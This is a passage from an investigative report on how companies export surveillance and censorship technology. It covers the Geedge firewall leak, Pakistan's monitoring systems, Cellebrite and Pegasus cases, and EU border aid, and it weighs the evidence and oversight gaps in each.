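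*Geedge Cases* (Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leak contained 572 GiB of documents, source code and compiled programs from Geedge and from MESA, a laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Rights groups, technical researchers and newspapers spent almost a year studying more than 100,000 documents before publishing in September 2025. The investigators included the digital forensics group InterSecLab, Amnesty International, Justice for Myanmar, Canada's *Globe and Mail*, Austria's *Der Standard* and the Dutch outlet Follow the Money.

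In August 2026, Ablove, Walker and colleagues published the first code analysis of a core component of a national censorship system, in *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak*. Code is better evidence than a sales brochure, which may list functions that the product lacks.

Geedge didn't answer the journalists' questions, so it hasn't confirmed the files, but other evidence supports them. Amnesty International found independent traces of a Geedge vice president's meeting in Pakistan. It also found trade records showing that H3C R4900 servers, which look like the ones in the leaked screenshots, were shipped to Pakistan. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025), the French group Thales confirmed that Geedge was its client.

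InterSecLab concluded that Geedge had contracts with the governments of Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar, and a fifth it couldn't identify. Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) puts Kazakhstan first, around 2019, when its new president was promising a "state that listens". Ethiopia followed around 2021, after war broke out in Tigray, and Pakistan and Myanmar in 2023, two years after Myanmar's coup.

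Geedge's main product, the Tiangou Secure Gateway, sits in an internet provider's network and examines the contents of each packet of data that passes through, not only its address. Engineers call this deep packet inspection. The gateway can block websites and apps, and it can recognise and block VPNs, services that hide which sites a person visits. An expert told The Globe and Mail, in *Leaked files show a Chinese company is exporting the Great Firewall’s censorship* (2025), that in the past a provider might have bought ordinary filtering software, loaded a list of banned sites and left it alone. Now the government pays a company, which sends a team to install the system at the providers.

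Those providers may have Western backers. According to the files, Myanmar's Frontiir, which had received investment from Denmark, Norway and the UK, had Geedge hardware in its data centres. Frontiir denied helping with censorship or surveillance. Investors in such companies need standards that cover what the authorities can force the companies to install, just as aid donors need rules on police conduct.

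The supplier stays involved after installation. InterSecLab found that Geedge's system depends on remote management by employees in China, and that data about clients' internet users went to students at the MESA laboratory. Jamestown Foundation's *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* adds that software updates can give foreign clients functions first tested inside China. One function being tested in Xinjiang, the region where China has detained Uyghurs on a mass scale, maps a person's relationships from their contacts, online groups and apps. Another sends an alert when a chosen person changes SIM card or enters a certain area. The files describe these as Chinese projects, so they don't prove that Ethiopia or Pakistan has the same functions, but a client could acquire them without signing anything an outsider would notice.

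The leaked files show that Geedge helped Myanmar's junta block 55 apps, including Signal, WhatsApp and the anonymity network Tor. The junta also ordered 74 internet shutdowns in 2024, but that figure is weak evidence about Geedge because a shutdown needs only an order to internet providers.

### Pakistan's two systems

Unlike Geedge's other known buyers, Pakistan already had a national firewall, supplied by a company from a democracy. Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025) presents a year-long investigation that combined the leak with commercial trade databases, which list shipments by sender and recipient. The investigation covers an interception system and a censorship system, to which companies from six countries contributed.

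| Country | Company | What it supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Utimaco | Interception software that sorts through phone companies' subscriber data |
| United Arab Emirates | Datafusion | The monitoring centre in which agents read the results |
| Canada | Sandvine, now AppLogic Networks | The first firewall, installed in 2018 |
| United States | Niagara Networks | Hardware that taps fibre-optic cables, used in both firewalls |
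| China | Geedge Networks | The second firewall, from 2023 |
| China | New H3C, ELINC China | Servers made by the first company and shipped by the second, which is state-owned |
| France | Thales | Licensing software for Geedge's products |

The interception system, known as LIMS, lets an agent enter a phone number and obtain the phone's location, calls and text messages. The agent can also read the pages a person visits on unencrypted websites but sees only the name of an encrypted site. Pakistan's telecoms regulator makes the system a condition of operating in the country, so the phone and internet companies bought it from Datafusion. The armed forces and the intelligence service, ISI, use it. An export office that checked only the customer would therefore not have checked the end users.

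Datafusion used to be Trovicor, the German company whose technology Bahrain probably used to read activists' messages. The company was later acquired by the executives behind Nexa, formerly Amesys, the French company that equipped Gaddafi's agents in Libya. Neither scandal drove the people or the technology out of the surveillance market. Shipments to Pakistan for the interception system ran from 2014 to 2024. The German government refused to answer questions in parliament about export licences for Utimaco and Datafusion, so it is unclear whether any office in Germany ever reviewed the sales.

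Pakistan's censorship system, the Web Monitoring System, began with a public tender in 2018. The authorities wanted it to search the internet for "immoral" keywords and block what it found. The technology wasn't yet good enough for that, but it could block sites. Sandvine's equipment came through at least three Pakistani companies that had worked for the government: Inbox, SN Skies and A Hamson.

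The second firewall is much more capable. It can block VPNs, intercept email from badly configured servers and insert spyware into unencrypted web traffic. It can also use the national identity database to show who visited which site, and from which phone and SIM card. A status document dated 8 December 2023 recorded it at four points, including an exchange and a cable landing station where international traffic enters the country. Its blocking list then had 650,000 entries.

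The authorities held no public tender for the second system, and nobody has published its price. Media reports cited in the Amnesty slides suggest that Pakistan redirected an initial 5 billion rupees, about $17.9 million, from a research fund in November 2023, officially for a "Digital Information Infrastructure" initiative, a name that does not mention censorship. If that money was for the firewall, the amount is not far below the median for Chinese deals in Beraja and colleagues' data.

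Accounts differ on why the supplier changed. Global Voices attributes Sandvine's departure to pressure from US sanctions. However, The Globe and Mail reports that the United States did not add Sandvine to its Entity List, which restricts exports of American goods to listed organisations, until February 2024. By then the Chinese system had been running at several sites for at least two months. Fear of sanctions may have driven Sandvine out earlier, but the listing itself cannot have done so. The timing also shows that any gap between the two suppliers lasted less than a year.

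Sandvine, a Canadian company, had no way to take back its equipment when it left. The early version of the second firewall ran partly on Sandvine's old hardware, and the Niagara cable taps remained in use. A Hamson, the local partner that had gained experience importing Sandvine's products, now helped to install and maintain Geedge's.

It is less clear whether American firms helped with the upgrade itself. Amnesty International's *Sombras de control* (2025), the Spanish edition of the study's summary, lists American companies among those that provided technology for it in 2023. The later slides describe Niagara's hardware as reused from the first firewall, so the upgrade may not have needed a new American sale. Inkstick's *Deep Dive* reports that Niagara told Amnesty International it often doesn't know its end customers and sells mainly to finance, healthcare and energy companies. That is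 plausible, since any large network might use a cable tap like Niagara's.

Thales also disputes its role. Geedge used Thales's licensing software to limit how long a client could use a product. The Amnesty slides describe Geedge's machines as unable to operate without it. Thales replied that Geedge's software doesn't need the licensing product to function and that the product has nothing to do with surveillance. Both accounts may be right, because a program can be complete without a licence check and the client's copy can still stop working when the licence expires. In that case, Geedge uses the French component as an off switch to make sure clients pay.

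Amnesty International sent letters with its findings to 29 companies and government bodies, and only Niagara and AppLogic Networks answered. Utimaco and Datafusion had replied to earlier questions. The German and Canadian export offices acknowledged the letters but did not answer them.

### The American role in China's own system

The Chinese police forces whose contracts helped local companies become exporters also bought from American firms. In *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick*, Kang (2025) reported that an Associated Press investigation had concluded that American companies to a large degree designed and built China's surveillance system. The reporters used leaked emails, classified blueprints, thousands of procurement records and more than 100 interviews. The AP also published *Detailed findings from AP investigation*, which sets out the evidence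 by type of technology.

| Company | What the reporters documented | The company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Work from 2009 with the defence contractor Huadi on national policing and intelligence systems | "Old, stale interactions"; any misuse today is outside its control |
| Cisco | A 2008 presentation that its products could identify over 90% of web material from Falun Gong, a banned religious group | Disputes the allegations of its involvement and is committed to human rights |
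| Dell | Sales, with its then subsidiary VMware, of cloud software and storage to police or their data suppliers in Xinjiang and Tibet, even in 2022 | Carries out "rigorous due diligence" on export controls |
| Nvidia | Work with China's three biggest surveillance companies on AI cameras, until sanctions | Makes no surveillance systems and doesn't work with police in China |
| Intel | The same camera work, and a partnership with a fingerprinting firm that sold to Xinjiang police | No technical work with that firm since 2024; would act on credible misuse |
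| Thermo Fisher | DNA kits advertised to police as suited to "ethnic minorities like Uyghurs and Tibetans" | The kits cannot tell specific ethnic groups apart |
| Microsoft | Software in policing systems, including in Xinjiang | Found no evidence that it knowingly sold to police for upgrades of the main system |

HP and Motorola didn't respond, Oracle declined to comment on the record, and Esri, which makes mapping software, denied involvement. Those that replied generally said they had complied with export law. They may well have, because a US ban on exporting police equipment to China dates from the 1989 Tiananmen massacre and doesn't account for newer or general-purpose products. Raj Bhala, a trade law expert at the University of Kansas, saw "possible" violations in the kind of conduct described but wanted more facts.

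The best-documented link between an American product and detentions involves IBM's i2, a program that police use to find connections between people. IBM licensed a Shanghai company, Landasoft, to sell i2 to Chinese police. Landasoft then built its own version, and a project manager wrote in a leaked email that it was "developed based on i2". Landasoft's version powered the platform that scored and flagged people in Xinjiang. In one week of 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people as suspicious, and most of them were then detained.

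IBM says it cut ties with Landasoft in 2014, has barred sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015, and has no record of i2 sales to Xinjiang's Public Security Bureau. Leaked emails show IBM's agents selling i2 to police there. Both accounts could be true if the agents were the official sellers. Either way, IBM's sales ban could not affect a copy of i2 written by someone else.

These documents are strong evidence about the past, but many date from 2008 to 2019. Kang reports that the flow of American technology slowed considerably after that, as sanctions took effect and Chinese companies built on the technology they had or replaced it. But maintenance contracts for older IBM, Dell and Cisco equipment are still common, and Chinese police systems still depend on Intel and Nvidia chips.

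The evidence supports the view that Chinese companies developed their products for police forces whose databases and servers were largely American, but there is less evidence about exports. Proving that a camera in Nairobi or Lahore contains an American chip would require opening it, though there is circumstantial evidence for some products. Peterson and Hoffman describe Hikvision and Dahua as the world's two largest surveillance companies, so both must be among China's three biggest, and both sell abroad. Yitu, which worked with Dell on a police laptop with "all-race recognition", has also exported facial recognition.

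The American and French parts of Pakistan's firewall were small compared with Geedge's software and the Chinese servers. If a democracy withheld a component to disable such a system, the buyer would probably already have it or be able to do without it. AI chips may be an exception, because they are harder to replace.

### The case for buying and selling

Governments that buy these systems mostly cite crime. Peterson and Hoffman accept that the technology streamlines ordinary police work and can speed up emergency responses, and a city with too few officers benefits when control room staff can see a car crash. Governments in Latin America and Southeast Asia justify purchases this way. But they often don't define "public security", which makes it hard to measure success or rule out a use.

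Cost and the lack of alternatives are stronger arguments for poorer countries. A loan with everything included may be the only offer a city receives. Until at least 2022, Chinese companies were the only ones proposing facial recognition standards at the International Telecommunication Union, the UN telecoms agency. Countries in Africa, Asia and the Middle East adopted the standards largely because nobody had proposed others. Pakistan can't easily claim that it lacked alternatives, because it bought interception technology from a German company and its first firewall from a Canadian one, and turned to a Chinese supplier when the Canadian company left.

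The sellers argue that their products are general-purpose. Cisco warned that holding it responsible could invite lawsuits over "legal exports of off-the-shelf goods and services". This argument is reasonable for a hard drive or a database sold without knowledge of the customer, but less convincing when the advertising mentions how the product will be used. The reporters found marketing by IBM, Dell, Cisco and Seagate that borrowed Communist Party phrases about suppressing protest, such as "stability maintenance". After deadly riots in Xinjiang in July 2009, an IBM pamphlet cited the violence and offered technology to "ensure urban safety and stability".

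Xinjiang's government says it uses surveillance to fight crime and terrorism, targets no ethnic group and does only what Western countries also do. The 2017 figures are hard to reconcile with the first two claims. Police software in a democracy may also flag people wrongly, but a court can release them if they are detained.

### Capacity and use

Amnesty International states that Pakistan's interception system allows the government to spy on more than four million people at once, about 2% of the population. This figure is the number of phones the system can handle. Nobody outside the agencies knows how many people they watch, or how many of those people are critics.

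Pakistan's Fair Trial Act requires a warrant to tap a phone, but court records show that no agency ever obtained one for information held in the Lawful Intercept Management System (LIMS). Since 2024, intelligence officers above a certain rank have had unlimited access without a warrant. The missing warrants are evidence that the system operates outside the law, and without them, researchers have no record from which to count its targets.

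Testimony supplies some of what the documents leave out. One Pakistani journalist told Amnesty International that after he published a story on corruption, the authorities questioned people he had spoken to, even on WhatsApp, about why he had called. He said he now goes months without speaking to his family. His account is good evidence that someone was watching him, but it doesn't identify the method. WhatsApp encrypts calls, so the authorities may have used LIMS data, hacked a phone or relied on an informant.

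The firewall's 650,000 entries have the same limitation. Unless somebody sorts them, a banned news site and a pornographic one count equally.

Xinjiang is the exception because reporters could trace a person from a tag such as "went on pilgrimage" to a risk score and a camp. They had a copy of Landasoft's software, internal documents and interviews with 16 former police officers, officials and engineers. The Geedge files come mostly from the seller and include manuals, code and project notes. They show what the company built and where it installed it, but reveal much less about whom its clients targeted.

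Which companies' files leak is also a matter of luck. Somebody passed on the Geedge and Landasoft files, but competitors whose files remain secret may have done the same work for the same kinds of clients. Apart from the regulator that runs Pakistan's firewall, the Geedge engineers who manage such systems from China are probably best placed to describe how it is used.

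## What forensic and purchase records show about Israeli exports

To study Israeli products, researchers have examined the phones of many journalists and activists for traces of a particular maker's tool. They also have public contracts and, in one Greek case, footage from a refugee camp's cameras. They have few leaked company files like those from Geedge.

### The cameras on Samos

Greece opened the camp on the island of Samos in 2021, far from the main town. Residents must press a finger to a scanner and wait at a turnstile to enter or leave. Some told the Greek organisation Homo Digitalis that this could take more than an hour. Cameras above the housing containers feed a system called Centaur. *Human Rights Should Still Matter When Countries Buy Tech That Kills* (Molnar, 2026) describes how Centaur passes camera and drone footage through motion analysis software to a control room at the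 migration ministry in Athens.

Two of the camp's suppliers are Israeli. Octopus makes the software that runs the camera network, and Viisights makes software that recognises behaviour. The investment firm AWZ Ventures owns or funds a large part of both. Viisights' watermark appeared on footage from the camp, which is better evidence of use than a contract, because a contract may list software that nobody installed. But the watermark doesn't show which behaviour the software flagged or what the guards did about it.

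In 2024 Greece's data protection authority fined the migration ministry €175,000 over Centaur and its biometric counterpart, Hyperion. The authority found that the ministry's impact assessment was inadequate and that the ministry had told the people under surveillance too little. The fine was the largest ever imposed on a Greek public body, but it was about 0.3% of the €55 million that the EU reportedly spent on the system. Molnar reports that it changed little in the camp. The authority fined the buyer but not the vendors, Viisights and Octopus.

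Molnar connects the purchase with the journalist Antony Loewenstein's argument in *The Palestine Laboratory*, which ties Israel's export success to its record of using the technology on a population under occupation. It's hard to establish how much that record helps. Viisights and Octopus supplied Israel's defence and public security ministries, but many security companies sell to their own government first. Beraja and colleagues showed that Chinese companies became more likely to export after winning police contracts. A similar test of Loewenstein's claim would compare Israeli companies that have worked in the West Bank with others that haven't.

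The claim is also more plausible for some products than for others. Pegasus and Cellebrite's tools rely on flaws their makers find in phones designed elsewhere, and experience at a checkpoint would help little with finding them. That experience could help a good deal with software that interprets how people move in front of a camera.

Molnar's main objection would hold even if the record did not help sell anything. EU human rights rules cover the weapons that member states sell but not what they buy. She asks whether a member state should be free to buy surveillance systems from a government that, according to a UN commission, has committed genocide in Gaza, a finding Israel rejects. In August 2026 Greece signed a $3.5 billion air defence agreement with Israel, which includes radars and an AI-enabled command centre. Regional conflict is part of Greece's rationale, but it is a stronger reason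 to buy missiles than to put a refugee camp under camera surveillance.

### Who decides what leaves Israel

The Defence Export Controls Agency, part of Israel's defence ministry, licenses spyware and other controlled cyber products. Israeli law generally requires one licence to market such a product abroad and another to export it. In August 2019 Israeli officials confirmed that companies could now get exemptions from the marketing licence for some products and countries, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Israel eased export controls on surveillance technologies amid criticism* (2019), which cites Reuters.

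Two years later the ministry tightened its export policy. In November 2021, the month the United States put NSO Group on its Entity List, Orbach (2021) reported in *Israel defense ministry slashes cyber export list, drops Saudi Arabia, UAE* that the ministry had cut the number of approved buyer countries from 102 to 37. The new list left out Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Morocco and Mexico, all of which had reportedly bought NSO's tools.

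The list of 37 countries published in *Israel cut cyber export list, excluding totalitarian regimes* (Paganini, 2021) doesn't quite match that title. The list included India, which V-Dem had reclassified as an electoral autocracy earlier that year, and left out Hungary and Poland, both EU members.

It isn't clear how strictly the list works. The Jerusalem Post's *Defense Min. limits countries Israeli cyber companies can sell to post-NSO* reported that the ministry would neither confirm nor deny the cut, and nobody explained whether all 65 missing countries had abused the technology. The Record's *Israel restricts cyberweapons export list by two thirds* carries a correction about sales to countries outside the list. The list may therefore have served less to ban sales to other countries than to make sales to listed countries easier.

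The ministry told The Jerusalem Post that it weighs "security, diplomatic and strategic factors", so its licensing decisions depend on more than its view of the buyer's police. The UAE and Morocco had established relations with Israel in 2020, and a government that wants such ties to last has a reason to approve sales. The ministry dropped both countries a year later, which suggests that American anger had come to matter more. DW's *Israel monitoring cyber exports closer* (2021) reports that in December 2021 the White House press secretary called NSO's software a serious risk to US personnel. The ministry has not published its reasons for each decision.

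The purchasing agency signs an end-use certificate promising how it will use the product. The ministry tightened its template for these certificates on 6 December 2021. According to Janes' *Israel tightens regulations around cyber exports*, buyers must now agree to use the products only to prevent terrorism or investigate serious crimes. An appendix adds that criticism of the state does not "in and of itself" count as a terrorist act. If a buyer breaks the agreement, the ministry can revoke the licence and the system could be shut down.

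A government with a compliant prosecutor can satisfy much of this on paper. After the 2024 protests against lithium mining, Serbia charged activists with "inciting the violent overthrow of the constitutional order", which carries up to eight years in prison. Overthrowing a government by force is widely accepted as a serious crime, so the promise depends on whether prosecutors bring the charge in good faith. An Israeli licensing officer would have to judge that from abroad.

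Israeli licensing also doesn't cover every company with Israeli roots. Circles, an affiliate of NSO, exported under Bulgarian licences.

### How investigators link a phone to a tool

Phone-extraction tools require physical access to the phone, which helps investigators. When the police connect a phone to the tool, the phone may keep a record of the connection, a leftover program or a crash report. Technicians check whether names and identifiers in these traces also appear in software that carries the maker's digital signature. If they do, the maker's tool was almost certainly connected to the phone. The technicians then compare the date of the trace with the dates when the police held the phone.

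In *From Protest to Peril*, the Citizen Lab, a research centre at the University of Toronto, applied this method to four phones from Jordan. It found traces that it attributes to Cellebrite "with high confidence". It later found one of the identifiers on the iPhone of the Russian activist Andrey Pivovarov. Because the identifier appears in both countries, it is evidence of the maker but not of a particular customer, so only the custody dates link the extraction to an agency.

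Spyware that arrives over the network leaves no custody record, so investigators have to identify who used it from the servers it contacts, its configuration and the choice of victims. NoviSpy, which Serbia made itself, was unusually easy to attribute. One sample connected directly to internet addresses of the Serbian secret service, BIA, and configuration data led to a BIA employee who had earlier been involved in trying to buy spyware from the Italian company Hacking Team. Amnesty International therefore attributed the attacks to BIA with high confidence. Pegasus customers rarely make such mistakes, and a trace of Pegasus alone does not show which government bought it.

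A few independent checks support the method. In Pivovarov's case, a forensic report from Russia's own interior ministry names the Cellebrite programs its experts used, and prosecutors had to give him a copy. Three Jordanian court files also record the use of Cellebrite's tools on activists' phones. After reviewing the Serbian cases, Cellebrite stopped some customers from using its products, which it probably would not have done if it thought the traces were false.

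Even so, a forensic trace of a company's tool doesn't prove that the company sold it to the agency. In 2015 Cellebrite alleged in an American court that a Russian competitor, Oxygen Software, had obtained an unauthorised copy of its system and reverse engineered parts of it. An agency could also have received a unit from a donor or a reseller.

### Pegasus in Jordan, Serbia and Brussels

NSO Group's customers have targeted people in both autocracies and democracies. In Jordan, The Citizen Lab and its partners have documented 39 cases dating from 2019 to 2023. One of the first they published was that of the human rights lawyer Hala Ahed, whose phone was infected in March 2021. In February 2024 they added 35 more lawyers, activists and journalists. The choice of victims suggests that Jordan's own authorities were responsible, but a foreign intelligence service could also have wanted to spy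 on Jordanian journalists.

Neither Jordan nor Serbia was among the 37 countries on Israel's shortened 2021 list of approved export destinations. Yet Pegasus targeting continued in Jordan into 2023, and SHARE Foundation found Pegasus on a Serbian student's iPhone in 2026. Older licences may have remained valid, the ministry may have approved individual sales outside the list, or a foreign customer may have been responsible. In either of the first two cases, the shorter list did not stop Pegasus from operating in countries no longer on it.

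NSO would not confirm that the Serbian government was its customer but said that it reviews all credible allegations of misuse. An activist whom Amnesty International calls "Goran" said the attack made him consider leaving his organisation.

Approved countries have had scandals too. The Citizen Lab's *Espionage Against the European Parliament* (2026) reports that someone hacked Stelios Kouloglou with Pegasus while he served on the European Parliament's committee of inquiry into spyware. The attackers could have read confidential documents and followed the committee's deliberations.

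Forensic findings rarely lead to a conviction, and the best-known exception involves another company, Intellexa. The Greek journalist Thanasis Koukakis needed almost five years to obtain a ruling that someone had spied on him with Intellexa's Predator spyware. *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware* (Rijtano, 2026) reports that in February 2026 a court convicted four people linked to the company, including its founder, Tal Dilian, a former Israeli military intelligence commander. They face sentences of up to eight years. In 2023 the European Parliament called for a fund to pay victims' legal costs and for free technical help, but neither existed three years later.

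### What Cellebrite promises

Cellebrite is a better test of a seller's standards than NSO because it has published more of its rules and publicly acted on them. It licenses its products "strictly for lawful use", with a warrant or the owner's consent. In a statement first issued in December 2024, Cellebrite (2024) said it reviews countries every year, and whenever politics shift, using indexes of democracy, human rights and the rule of law. An Ethics and Integrity Committee has advised its board since 2021.

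Cellebrite also claims to have voluntarily stopped selling to customers in more than 60 countries since 2020. That is costly for a company with clients in about 100 countries, and it suggests that the reviews do lead to refusals. But Cellebrite didn't name the countries in its statement, so outsiders can't check whether sales there stopped. The company also has an incentive to be careful, since revelations of abuse could reduce its revenue, as it warned American investors in 2021.

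### Four countries where phones tested the promise

**Serbia.** Amnesty International interviewed 13 people whom the Serbian authorities had targeted and examined the phones of two dozen activists and journalists. In at least two cases, including Slaviša Milanov's, the authorities used Cellebrite's tool to unlock the phone and then installed NoviSpy. Cellebrite replied, correctly, that its products don't install malware, but the authorities could install the spyware only because Cellebrite's tool had unlocked the phones.

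In its first response, published on 16 December 2024, Cellebrite promised to investigate. Nine days later Serbian police detained a student who had tried to attend a ruling party rally. Amnesty International afterwards found evidence that they had used Cellebrite's technology on the student's phone, so bad publicity alone evidently did not deter the police. Business and Human Rights Centre's *Serbia* reports at least two further cases that Amnesty International had not yet described in detail.

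When Cellebrite announced on 25 February 2025 that it was suspending Serbian customers, Amnesty International's *Serbia* (2025) called for a halt to all exports of surveillance or forensic technology to the country until it had independent oversight. In April, the interior ministry renewed its licences under a four-year agreement it had signed with the reseller MRG Import-Export in 2022, so it needed no new tender. According to SHARE Foundation, this was the fourth order under the agreement. It extended the licences to mid-2026 and left the police with 15 licences for the tablet version, which officers can use outside a laboratory.

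**Russia.** In September 2020 the Israeli lawyer Eitay Mack petitioned a Tel Aviv court over Cellebrite's sales to Russia's Investigative Committee, and in March 2021 the company cancelled its Russian and Belarusian contracts. On 31 May police took the human rights activist Andrei Pivovarov off a plane in St Petersburg and arrested him. The Citizen Lab's *Russia Breaks Into Human Rights Activist’s Phone With Cellebrite* dates the extraction of his phone's data to around 17 June. The phone was an iPhone 12, then Apple's newest model, so a customer whose contract had been cancelled could still open a current phone three months later.

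The police experts searched Pivovarov's data for names from the opposition, including the human rights lawyer Anastasiya Burakova. A hacking group linked to Russia's security service, the FSB, later tried and failed to trick Burakova into opening an attachment. The Citizen Lab considers it possible that the hackers used data from Pivovarov's phone to choose their targets, but it hasn't shown this. The police couldn't get past the encryption on his MacBook.

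Cellebrite (2026) replied that it left Russia more than five years ago, that its old technology is ineffective there today, and that any use after March 2021 was "entirely unauthorized". These claims may be true, but they don't explain why the tool kept working after the company withdrew permission. Much of an older UFED kit works offline, and Cellebrite could not reliably switch it off.

Cellebrite says it is moving all its licences to subscriptions, so that a device will "immediately stop working" when the licence expires. That would have prevented much of what happened in Russia, but it would not help where a reseller renews the subscription, as reportedly happened after the company stopped selling to Hong Kong.

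The Citizen Lab published seven cases from Jordan dating from late 2023 to mid-2025, when Jordanians were protesting almost daily over Gaza. Four cases rely on evidence from the phones and three on court files. In five of the seven, the authorities invoked the 2023 Cybercrime Law, which punishes "fake news" and content that incites "sedition". A court fined one defendant about $7,000 for posts on X that criticised Arab governments' policy towards Israel.

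In one of the court cases, the police needed only to find out whether a youth activist's phone was logged in to a certain Facebook account, but they extracted everything they could. Screenshots in the court file show an open tab for passwords. The police found no trace of the account. In the two other court cases the tool failed, once because the owner had not given up the passcode and once because the phones required the owner's face to unlock.

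Cellebrite replied through a public relations firm that it does not comment on specifics. The Citizen Lab noted that the reply did not deny any of the findings.

Kenyan police arrested Boniface Mwangi, an activist who plans to run for president in 2027, on 19 July 2025. When they returned his phones in September, his Samsung no longer needed a password. The Citizen Lab's *Not Safe for Politics* (2026) found traces of Cellebrite from 20 and 21 July. This is the weakest of the four attributions because it rests on one application name from one phone. But the dates fall within the period when police held his phones, and Amnesty International and others link the same name to Cellebrite. Business and Human Rights Centre's *Cellebrite (part of Sun Corporation) has not responded* records that the company did not answer the Centre's questions about the case.

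| Country | Evidence | Cellebrite's response |
|---|---|---|
| Serbia | Traces on several phones; spyware installed afterwards | Stopped "relevant customers" after ten weeks; the interior ministry later renewed licences |
| Russia | Traces on one iPhone; an official forensic report | Had already cancelled contracts, but the tool still worked |
| Jordan | Traces on four phones; three court files | No comment on specifics; no known cancellation |
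| Kenya | Traces on one phone | No reply; no known cancellation |

Cellebrite acted in Serbia but apparently not in Jordan or Kenya, possibly because Serbia's breach was unusually clear. Nobody showed Milanov any legal basis for the search, and the authorities used the access to plant spyware. Kenyan police were executing a search warrant, and Jordanian authorities were investigating offences under Jordanian law. Cellebrite requires a warrant "or appropriate equivalent depending on the jurisdiction", so some of these searches may have complied.

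The Citizen Lab argues that this condition is too weak. International human rights law protects peaceful protest and criticism of the police, even where national law makes them crimes, and the UN's principles on business and human rights expect companies to respect that law. By this standard, a seller has to look at what a country prosecutes as well as whether a judge signed the form. Cellebrite already consults indexes on the rule of law, and it could see that Jordan uses its cybercrime law against critics without examining individual prosecutions. Between September 2023 and September 2024, Jordan brought 2,928 prosecutions under the law's article on fake news and defamation alone.

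Another explanation is that Cellebrite responds to pressure. It withdrew from Bangladesh after a campaign against its stock market listing, and from Russia after Mack's petition. The Citizen Lab calls the company's approach reactive and selective. Cellebrite does not reveal why some exposed customers lost their licences and others apparently kept them.

### The same tool in European hands

In its 2025 annual filing, Cellebrite described its typical police customers as units that investigate serious crimes, such as homicide and child exploitation. Statewatch found its tools being used on people accused of minor offences or, in some cases, of no offence. In Germany, officials seized the phone of a Gambian, Julika Simon, during deportation proceedings. Statewatch's *UK police using Israeli tools to scrape devices of pro-Palestine activists* (2026) reports that police in Manchester harvested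 messages from activists' phones.

Cellebrite has promoted its technology for searching migrants' phones. Privacy International's *Surveillance Company Cellebrite Finds a New Exploit* describes a company salesperson in Morocco telling officials from around the world that 77% of refugees arrive without documents and 43% have a smartphone on their journey. On this view, a phone could reveal who its owner is and why they came. Cellebrite's terms accept freely given consent in place of a warrant, but asylum seekers can hardly consent freely when they depend on the officials holding their phones.

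European courts have begun to set limits on access to phone data that would also apply to Cellebrite's customers. In October 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that national law must specify which kinds of offence justify access to a phone's data. It also required a proportionality test and prior approval by a court or independent authority. In January 2026 France's highest criminal court treated extracting data from a prisoner's phone as a search of the person, which needs either consent or a judge's permission.

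Cellebrite's terms refer to local law, so rulings like these make its standard stricter in France without any change to the contract. In Jordan, the same clause gives people no more protection than the courts there provide.

### What the phones cannot show

Cellebrite says it supports nearly 3 million legally sanctioned investigations a year. That is more than 500 for each of its roughly 5,300 law enforcement clients. Most are probably ordinary criminal cases, and The Citizen Lab accepts that the technology has legitimate uses. Published abuses number in the dozens at most, so a defender of the company could argue that misuse is extremely rare.

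These numbers can't support that conclusion. The 3 million presumably include every search that local procedure allowed, which may cover most of the Jordanian cases. The abuses come only from people who reached a forensic laboratory. For a case to be counted, the police must return the phone, and its owner must suspect something, avoid erasing it and agree to publication. Pivovarov's phone reached The Citizen Lab in autumn 2025, more than four years after the extraction. In Jordan, the laboratory knows of dozens of cases beyond the seven it published, and the people whose phones it examined asked for anonymity because they feared reprisals.

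Official papers and published forensic findings can each reveal searches that the other omits. The Russian report lists extraction work on three phones, a MacBook and six SIM cards, according to a letter from the digital rights group Access Now, but the published traces come from one iPhone. In Jordan, technicians found signs of Cellebrite on a human rights defender's phone, but the court file mentioned only screenshots that officers took by hand.

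Researchers have neither forensic nor purchase records for many buyers. The Citizen Lab lists reported abuses in ten countries and has forensic confirmation for four of them. It also names 14 more countries, including Saudi Arabia, Vietnam and Ethiopia, where it has found worrying sales but has no results from examined phones. A country where people are afraid to send a phone abroad for analysis would look the same in these lists as one where the police behave well.

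Cellebrite could supply some of the missing evidence. In its letters about Jordan, the Citizen Lab asked the company to leave a unique customer identifier on every phone that its tools copy, and to make the tools keep a log that nobody can alter. Investigators could then link a trace to an agency, and the company could compare an agency's searches with its warrants. Cellebrite's first reply did not mention the proposal.

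## What auditors and ombudsmen found in EU border aid

Cellebrite can refuse to explain why it keeps or drops a customer, but EU institutions that give surveillance equipment to other countries are less free to stay silent because two EU watchdogs can ask for their files. The European Ombudsman investigates complaints about poor administration but can't issue binding orders. The European Court of Auditors checks how the EU spends its money. Between 2022 and 2024, both examined the EU's border aid, mainly in Africa, and asked whether officials had considered the risks to people's rights before approving it.

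### Where the money comes from

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up the Emergency Trust Fund for Africa in October 2015, at the height of that year's migration crisis. According to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU trust fund for Africa* (2024), the fund grew from €1.8 billion to more than €5 billion. About 88% came from the EU budget and the European Development Fund, and the rest from member states, Britain, Norway and Switzerland. By the end of 2023 it had paid out €4.5 billion in 27 countries.

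Much of this money paid for things like job creation and help for refugees. About 31% went to migration management, which includes border control. In North Africa, just under a quarter of the money committed after April 2018, or roughly €125 million, went to border management.

The Commission wanted the EU Emergency Trust Fund for Africa to act quickly, and the Commission could even use the money in countries where it had no political agreement for ordinary development aid. Donor governments vote on projects in an operational committee, which African governments attend as observers. The fund pays a UN agency, a member state's ministry or another body to carry out each project, and that body usually buys the equipment and hands it over. Italy's interior ministry, for example, has a €42 million contract for border management in Libya, according to the fund's *Support to Integrated Border and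 Migration Management in Libya First Phase*.

The fund stopped signing contracts for new operations in December 2021. Its successor, the Neighbourhood, Development and International Cooperation Instrument (NDICI), is a much broader foreign aid budget that aims to spend 10% on migration and displacement. The European Commission's *EU Support for Border Management Institutions in Libya and Tunisia* (2021) shows that border agencies were among its early recipients.

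The European Commission reported the whole fund as development aid. Under the rules of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that compiles aid statistics, such aid must mainly serve the welfare of the recipient country, and donors shouldn't use it to pursue their own migration policy. The European Court of Auditors found three projects with activities that broke these rules because they delivered ineligible items or at least partly served the donors' interest in border control. The Commission replied that it had assigned the ineligible activities to contributions that weren't subject to the aid rules.

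### One project, from draft to contract

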